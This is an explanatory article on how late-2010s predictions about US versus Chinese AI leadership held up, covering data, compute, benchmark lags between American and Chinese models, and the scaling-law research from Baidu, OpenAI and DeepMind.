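# Data, talent, capital or compute: how late-2010s predictions about AI leadership held up

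## What did it mean to say that one input would decide AI leadership?

Between 2016 and 2020, investors, officials and researchers tried to forecast which country would lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them compared the United States with China, and many based their forecast on a single *input*, meaning something that AI development uses up or depends on. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor in Beijing, gave most weight to data. Others chose skilled people, money or computing power. AI needs all four. Calling one of them *decisive* is the stronger claim that countries hold it in unequal amounts and that this inequality explains which of them leads.

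### How developers train a model

Older AI programs ran on rules that people wrote. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on chess knowledge that programmers and grandmasters had coded by hand. In *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for US Defense Department officials, Allen (2020) contrasted this with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples that people supply. Nearly all recent progress in AI has come from machine learning.

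To build a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, developers start with a *neural network*, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called the model's *weights* or parameters, are random at first, so the program's answers are no better than guesses. The developers feed in a photograph and compare the output with the correct answer, and a training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this for every photograph in the collection, usually going through it many times. This repeated adjustment is called *training*. When it ends, the weights stay fixed and the model can sort photographs from outside the collection.

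The data here are the photographs and their correct answers. People choose the network and the algorithm, clean the data, often write the answers, and step in when a training run goes wrong. Money pays for the people and the machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

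*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models. Researchers count it in chips or in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* includes a worked example for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the present boom. AlexNet needed about 750 million multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion operations, to process one image. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, and training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. The total was roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which two gaming graphics cards completed in less than a week. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 200 million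 times AlexNet's total.

Models near the top of that range are usually *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations of training compute, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained. Developers can keep a model's weights private and sell access to it over the internet, or they can publish the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, including a competitor in another country.

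### Why labelled data looked like the scarce ingredient

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game startled professionals. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) quotes the Go master Fan Hui calling it "not a human move". The AI that companies were selling at the time did more routine work, such as recognising faces, transcribing speech, translating text and choosing which product to show a shopper next. Each system typically did one such job.

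Products like these relied mainly on *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, called a label. Such *labelled data* might be photographs with the names of the objects in them, or recordings with their transcripts. Allen gave a common rule of thumb that image recognition needed at least 5,000 labelled examples per category for decent performance. By that rule, a system meant to tell a thousand kinds of object apart would need at least five million labels. Labels were expensive, and for tasks like face recognition most companies paid people to write them.

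Some firms got their labels free. When an online shop recommends a product, the customer either buys it or doesn't, and that choice is the label. Allen saw this as a major reason internet companies took up machine learning before others did.

Allen also explained why data looked decisive. Nearly all machine-learning systems ran on commodity hardware, and nearly all the best algorithms were free to anyone, so "having enough of the right data tends to be the key". This is an argument by elimination, since an input that everyone can buy or download can't separate the leader from the rest. It would no longer hold if the best systems came to need chips that not everyone could get. Allen was advising managers on ordinary projects and drew no conclusion about which country would lead. Forecasters who did draw one needed only to add that the country with the most people online, and the most workers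 available to write labels, would have the most labelled data.

AlphaGo already fitted this picture badly. It learned partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts according to a reward, here a win or a loss. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no records of human games and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. (Allen attributes this figure to AlphaGo.) Generating that data took only computing power. Allen had fair reasons for treating games as a special case. A simulator can play Go at any speed and nothing bad happens when the program loses, whereas a self-driving car has to learn in real time on roads where a crash can kill. In 2020 it was reasonable to expect that most useful AI would keep needing labels.

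Developers of language models got round the shortage another way. They train the models to predict the next word of a text, so the text already contains the correct answer and nobody has to add it. The later stage of refining a model for use is still highly labour-intensive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although artificially generated data is now reducing the work.

### The AI triad

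Ben Buchanan gave the debate its standard vocabulary in an August 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He summarized the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the *AI triad*. His example was GPT-3, whose engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, and ran the training on high-performance computers for days.

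Buchanan presented the division as one that computer scientists had long used, and OpenAI had named the same factors two years earlier. He added the argument that policymakers should think in these terms. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he argued that they were neglecting compute in particular.

Members of the triad can partly substitute for one another, which makes it harder to call any one of them decisive. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A country short of chips can therefore make up some of the shortfall with better algorithms, and one with poor algorithms can compensate by using more compute. How far one input can replace another is an empirical question, and the answer may change over time.

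The triad leaves out talent and capital because all three of its parts depend on them. Researchers devise the algorithms, engineers keep thousands of chips working together, and workers clean and label data. Capital buys the chips and pays the salaries. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) calls hardware, data and algorithms the building blocks of AI, and lists the workforce and funding separately as "enablers".

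Imbrie and her co-authors thought that advances in algorithms were unlikely to give either the United States or China a durable advantage, because AI researchers publish much of their work and share their software tools. A country can, however, hold on to the people who produce the algorithms. Daniels and Chang accordingly listed data, AI scientists and engineers, and compute among the new elements of national power, along with organisations able to adapt to the technology. The forecasts therefore left out algorithms and considered data, talent, capital and compute.

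### What "leadership" could mean

A forecast that one input would decide AI leadership also needs a definition of leadership. A country might lead by having the most capable models, publishing the most or the best research, having the largest AI industry, using AI most widely, or gaining the most military advantage from it. Imbrie and colleagues warned in January 2020 that no single formula could determine who was winning.

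Which country led in AI already depended on how leadership was measured. In August 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared the United States, China and the European Union in six categories. It put the United States first in talent, research, development and hardware, and China first in adoption and data. A scorecard like this mixes inputs, such as talent, hardware and data, with outcomes, such as adoption. If having the most data counts as part of leading, then the claim that data decides who leads is partly true by definition, and no evidence could fully refute it.

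Which country leads in AI still depends on the measure. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual statistical survey of AI, reported that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. China was ahead in publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, against 61% in Singapore. The size of the American lead in models also depends on how it is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, a much wider gap than 2.7%.

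Military leadership is the hardest kind to judge. Daniels and Chang argued that analysts have never found a measure of national power that works across different conflicts, because power depends on the contest. They cited Japan, which in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, but still built a navy that could challenge the American one. Without a war, it may not be clear whether a forecast about military AI was right.

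From here on, "AI leadership" means having the most capable models unless otherwise stated. The disputed inputs are used to build models, so claims about them are easiest to check against model capability.

It also matters whether a claim is about companies or countries. For many products of the 2010s, a search engine with a billion users plainly had better data than a start-up, but it doesn't follow that the country with more internet users has better data. China had more than 800 million mobile internet users by the time Imbrie and his co-authors wrote, but the most valuable American technology firms earned most of their revenue abroad and so had users of many nationalities. Imbrie and his co-authors concluded that neither country had a general advantage in data, and that one could assess their relative strength only for particular sectors, applications or enterprises.

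National totals also hide who owns the work and where it is done. DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American owner, and Imbrie and co-authors counted its work on game-playing among the achievements of US-owned companies. A national advantage may be the advantage of a handful of firms in one place. In 2025 California accounted for $218 billion of the $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026).

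### Three questions and four verdicts

The same three questions apply to every input:

1. Does the leading country have the most of it?
2. Does the size of the lead match the size of the advantage?
3. What happened when a country gained or lost it?

Checking whether the leading country has more of the input is a weak test. With only two serious contenders, the leader would have more of an irrelevant input about half the time. If the leader has less of the input than its rival, that is strong evidence against the forecast, but having more is only weak evidence for it.

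The second question is whether a lead in one input brings a proportionate lead in AI. In Lynch's figures, American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23.1 times China's, while the American lead in model performance was 2.7%. This may mean that money matters less than people who expected capital to decide the race thought, or that private investment is a poor measure of Chinese capital, since the state also invests through its own funds. The percentage lead in performance also doesn't show how long the gap would take to close. A better measure is the *capability lag*, the number of months between a leading model's release and the release of the first rival model that matches it.

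The third question comes closest to an experiment, because a change in the supply of an input can separate its effect from other differences between two countries. The clearest case is compute, since US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. The experiment is imperfect because companies respond by stockpiling, finding substitutes and improving their methods.

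Each forecast then receives one of four verdicts. It *held up* if it came true for the reason the forecaster gave. It *held up in part* if only some of it came true, or if the forecaster named the right leader but the wrong cause. It *failed* if events contradicted its main claim. It was *too vague to test* if it didn't say what leading meant or set a date, so that almost any outcome would have fitted it.

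## Did China overtake the United States when forecasters said it would?

China did not overtake the United States in AI models. American companies held the top place in the main overall rankings from 2023 to December 2026, although Chinese developers came within a few months of them. China does lead in research citations, patents and factory robots. How well a forecast with a target date held up therefore depends on what the forecaster expected China to lead in, and some forecasters never made that clear.

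### What the forecasters said, and when

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for Chinese AI as a whole to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the industry, ending with a core AI sector worth 1 trillion yuan in 2030. Some Americans soon treated the government's targets as a forecast.

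Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, discussed the plan that November at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, his own estimate was that the American lead would continue for five years and "then that China will catch up extremely quickly", which would put the turning point in late 2022.

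The more famous dates came when Schmidt restated Beijing's timetable, in which China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the industries by 2030. Defense One's headline gives the 2025 date as Schmidt's own prediction, but the timetable as a whole can't have been his, because he expected the US lead to last until 2022. He may still have thought 2025 was about right, since he found the plan believable.

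Schmidt's version also went further than the plan, which promised a lead in *some* technologies by 2025. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a CNAS commentary from the following month, overstated the plan in the same way, claiming China had announced that it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025. It did give reasons to take China seriously. Chinese programmers routinely won international machine-learning competitions, and Baidu had built a speech-recognition system that outperformed humans a year before any Western firm did.

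Kai-Fu Lee gave the shortest timetable. Presenting his new book *AI Superpowers* at New York University in 2018, he predicted that China could pass the United States in the sophistication of its business AI "in as few as two years", according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. His main reason was China's data. His wording implies that this could happen as early as about 2020, but it gives no latest date.

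The easiest forecast to check, which covered research rather than models, came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, in March 2019. Its researchers counted each country's share of the most-cited AI papers and extended the trends. They projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% in 2025.

### Who had the best models

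The longest consistent record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag was never shorter than four months or longer than 14. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, while the highest-scoring Chinese models, from Alibaba and Moonshot, were at about 145. (Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so some of the "American" lead is London's work.)

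The index uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each benchmark gets two numbers. Its difficulty, *d*, is the capability a model needs in order to score 50%, and its slope, *a*, is how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability *c* should then score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

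Epoch fits all the benchmarks together and gives each model the value of *c* that best predicts its scores. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, and Epoch doesn't have to set each benchmark's weight by hand.

Epoch AI's published average for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch found that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months and 8 points since January, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

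The gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because around April 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and China's closed models were no better. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, against 150.2 for Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

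### What a 2.7% lead means

Stanford's widely quoted figure of 2.7% for March 2026 seems to show a much smaller American lead. It comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

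That division has no useful meaning, because only the difference between two ratings matters. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where *D* is the difference in points. For 39 points this gives 56%. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model on the leaderboard and each model would still win exactly as often as before, but the American "lead" would become 8.4%. A better description is that voters preferred the American model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

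The American lead has shrunk whether it is measured in points or in win rates. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By the same formula, a gap of 300 points means that GPT-4 would have won about 85% of the time, so the leading American model's win rate fell from about 85% or more to 56% in under three years. These win rates also reflect the questions people happen to type into a chat window, many of which any good model answers well. Harder tasks can show differences between two models that voters find almost equal.

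### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of the gap made in the second half of 2026 range from about five weeks to seven months. Several concern Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, or its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October. The analyst scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on two indexes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how long a task open-weight and closed models can complete, using data from the testing organisation METR. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking and summarised the work in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a scale built for comparing models over time.

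| Who measured | What they compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier, many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, many benchmarks | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
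| AISI | Open-weight with closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight with closed models, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis progress scale | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The two rows from scaling01 describe the same model in the same week, so they differ only because of the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked Kimi K3 third in July with 57 points, against 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of that index, as scaling01 points out, and Kimi K3 was good at both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

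Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking. It scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack.

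Developers can also prepare, deliberately or not, for tests whose questions are public. On 27 October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private questions or held-back answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one test of work in a computer terminal, with 67%. But it scored 34% on a scientific test of the same kind, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 37% on a set of expert questions where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. It is hard to tell how much of the wider gap came from keeping questions or answers private, because the new index also has more science and harder programming tasks.

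By early December Claude Fable 5.2 led this index with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. 祁 (2026) noted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same Kimi model had been fourth under the old tests. 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, defends the new version, arguing that long autonomous work and difficult engineering now matter most. Users' experience also supports this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they kept using Fable for their daily work.

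Raschka's 93 days is a much smaller gap than twelfth place suggests, partly because American companies release models so often that a rival three months behind can have many ahead of it. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the current period.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Counting from October, when Moonshot first released the model without its weights, would put the initial lag under two months.

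China was ahead in one comparison here, among models that anyone can download. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so China led the United States in this category by about three months.

These figures leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that if Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, the public got Fable 5 after a delay of 114 days. Measuring from the end of training would add delays like these to the American lead, minus any delays at Chinese developers, whose length outsiders don't know. Cloutier and colleagues argue that such delays are not new and so shouldn't distort the trend.

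In July, scaling01 expected talk of China catching up to end once the public could use Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both were out by October, and the prediction was about half right. The gap on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index was wide, but on Raschka's scale Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 within 64 days.

Finally, the lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Policymakers may care more about how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview between 6.6 and 12.5 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. On hacking, Chinese developers have caught up with a later model faster than that. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks, though neither completed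 the hardest one.

It is less certain that the lag is shrinking for good. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and find that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. That is only three data points, and each new period began with a closed model jumping ahead. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from March 2026, estimates instead that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. The British hacking tests support some narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held since then.

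### Scoring the forecasts about models

Schmidt's five-year forecast period ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United States still led and, judging by Arena's ratings six months later, its lead was large. Chinese developers then quickly closed most of the gap, as Schmidt expected, but they haven't drawn level on any broad index. His forecast therefore held up in part, and would have held up better if "catch up" meant only gaining ground.

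The Chinese government's 2020 goal of keeping pace was too vague to test because it included no measure of success. China probably didn't meet it in language models, since three years later its best model would have lost about 85% of comparisons with GPT-4. As Beijing wrote it, the goal for 2025 was to lead in some technologies and applications, and China's open-weight models alone probably met it. China didn't meet the goal as Schmidt paraphrased it ("better than us"), because American models were still several points ahead on Epoch's index at the end of 2025.

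Lee's forecast was too vague to test. Lee hedged it with "could" and "as few as", and there is no agreed measure of a country's sophistication in business AI. Anyone who left the lecture believing that China would be ahead by 2020 was wrong about models, but Lee was mostly talking about business, and a lead in how widely businesses use AI is different from a lead in models.

### Papers, patents, robots and adoption

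The Allen Institute's forecast did better. Rogelberg gives China 20.6% of all citations to AI publications in 2024 and the United States 12.6%, a lead in the direction the institute's researchers projected. Total citations can't confirm their exact dates, because China publishes more papers and could collect more citations overall while the United States kept more of the most-cited 1% of papers. The forecast held up in part, but its 2025 date for the top 1% is still open because papers from that year will gather citations for years.

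The citation record did not predict who would have the best models. One likely reason is that American companies no longer publish much about how they build their models, so they earn few citations for their methods. Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute as "unknown" for most of the leading American models, while many Chinese open-weight models have an estimate that Epoch rates as likely or confident.

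None of these forecasters set a date for China's lead in patents, and trivial and important inventions count equally in patent totals.

China's lead is largest in robots. By Rogelberg's figures, China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots against 34,200 in the United States, nearly nine times as many. This is good evidence about factory automation but weaker evidence about AI, because many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without machine learning. China also has far more factory work to automate.

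Adoption is harder to score. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune in 2026 that wider adoption was one reason to expect China to win. The United States ranks low in Stanford's figures on generative AI use, so a country can build the best models without being their heaviest user. But the American rank doesn't show that China is ahead, and a count of people who use chatbots is a poor measure of the business applications Lee had in mind.

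### The goals for 2030

Two of Beijing's goals are due in four years. Whether China meets its numerical target for the AI industry will depend on which companies its statisticians count as part of the core AI sector. The other goal, becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation, has no numerical target. China could already claim to have met it based on citations, but it doesn't lead in frontier models.

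Extending current trends doesn't settle whether China will overtake the United States either. In July 2026 scaling01 projected the two countries' scores forward on both indexes, and Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. Three months later Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and the gap between the two countries was then four times the one used for the 2027 projection.

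## What did scaling laws show about data and compute?

The forecasters of 2017 and 2018 argued about which input mattered most without knowing how much a model improves when its developers double the data or compute. Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind measured this between 2017 and 2022. They expressed their results as *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The laws implied that language models would keep improving as developers added compute, and that the amount of text needed would grow more slowly than the compute. The public web held more than enough text for several years.

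### Baidu's learning curves

The first broad measurement of scaling came from the Chinese company Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered four tasks: classifying images, recognising speech, translating German into English and predicting the next word or character of a text. The researchers took leading network designs for each task and cut the training data into subsets, each about twice as large as the last. On each subset they trained networks of many sizes and kept the one that made the fewest mistakes on examples outside the training data. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single chip.

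On every task, once there was enough data to do better than guessing, the error followed the same kind of formula:

error = α × m^(−β)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network design, and β sets how steeply the error falls. The formula is a *power law*, so every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−β).

| Task | β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
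|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

The two prediction tasks use a different measure of error from the other three, so comparisons between rows are rough.

Better designs lowered the error at every data size but left β almost unchanged. For example, changing the training algorithm cut the character models' error by about 5%, which 1.7 times the data would also have done on that task's curve. A rival with a plainer method could therefore catch up by collecting more data.

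This seemed to favour whoever had the most data, and Hestness and colleagues expected language models to need far more of it. But on the largest datasets for each task, their chips ran out of memory, and their longest training runs took six weeks. They concluded that computing power had to keep growing too.

### Text that contains its own answers

Next-word prediction had the flattest curve in Baidu's table, so it needed the most data, but its data cost the least. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", for example, the model is given "the" and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "cat", the word that did come next, more probable. Next, the model is given "the cat" and predicts again. The six-word sentence provides five such exercises and the correct answer to each. Researchers call this *self-supervised*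 training.

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Researchers measure a model's error by its *loss*. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average this over the whole text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

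The dataset behind the best-known scaling laws shows how little human work it takes to produce these exercises. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, collected 20 million web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. The pages contained about 23 billion tokens, which provided nearly as many exercises. They relied on human judgement only to choose the pages, keeping links that Reddit users had given a score of at least three.

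### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' depth and width, which hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Scale mattered far more, and each kind of scale had its own power law:

- With ample data, loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters.
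- With a large enough model, loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where *D* is the number of tokens.
- With compute as the limit, loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where *C* is compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and the developer divides it in the best way between a larger model and more text.

Ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20% and ten times the compute by 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. (The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.)

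An 11% reduction in loss from ten times the compute matters because small changes in loss add up over a passage. If the loss falls by 11% from 3.0, the typical probability the model gives the right token rises only from 5% to 7%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, however, the probability it gives the whole correct text becomes more than 100 trillion times higher. To predict that well, a model must learn more of what makes text predictable, including grammar, facts and the steps of an argument.

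Developers can't predict from a model's loss which abilities will appear, or when. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth curve doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," it said. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training runs and a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton had already argued that compute drove progress, but this paper gave developers a formula they could use to plan chip purchases.

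Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain why the laws held, and they found that their equations eventually contradicted each other. If training text grows with compute as slowly as they advised, then at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. They concluded that the laws would break down by that point.

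### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the laws at a much larger scale with GPT-3, training eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences between them came from size and the compute that size requires. The largest took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much as the smallest. Loss followed the power law almost exactly over this extended range.

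The amount of available text did not limit training. Brown and colleagues had about 500 billion tokens after filtering, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used less than half of the Common Crawl text, and none of it more than once. They repeated only small, high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, which they used about three times.

The experiment also showed that compute could partly replace human labels. Until then, developers adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Users of GPT-3 could instead type a few examples, usually 10 to 100, in front of their question, without changing the model's weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, an older Google model called BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after further training on 125,000 labelled examples. GPT-3, which was trained with about 590 times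 as much compute, averaged 71.8 with 32 examples in front of each question. The best model with further training on labelled examples still scored higher, at 89.0.

Arithmetic was the clearest case of a new ability. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time. GPT-3, with 13 times the compute, got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, though only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Under Kaplan's compute law, loss should fall by only about 12% between the two models. Memorising the answers can't explain much of the gain, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17.

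The jump is partly an effect of the scoring, because a sum counted only if every digit was correct. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get 22% of three-digit sums right, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time will get 86% right. The model's accuracy on single digits may therefore have improved fairly steadily. Even so, the improvement makes the model useful to people who need the whole sum to be correct, when it wasn't before.

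In 2020 it was reasonable to think that the gains from scaling were running out. Some researchers had pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, because a recent doubling of model size had improved results by only 1.5%. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt and to 86% with them. It also had clear weaknesses, and scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

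*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on the model found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. But scaling still required talent. One participant compared the work to a particle accelerator, which needs many people with different skills.

### The 2022 correction

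For about two years, much of the industry followed Kaplan's mistaken advice to put most new compute into larger models. By early 2022, GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and their rivals had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but almost all had trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out whether there was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data.

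Compute depends on model size and text together. For every token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Learning takes about three times as many operations as predicting, as it did for AlexNet, which makes six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives about 3.1 × 10^23, which matches the figure above. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more parameters and more tokens. One of the ways in which Hoffmann and colleagues found the best choice was to fit this formula to their results:

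loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Minimising the sum for a fixed product of *N* and *D* gives the best model for a given amount of compute.

This method and two others gave nearly the same answer: model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. The earlier result differed partly because of the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own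 schedules. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at this scale, so the evidence for their rule comes mostly from smaller models.

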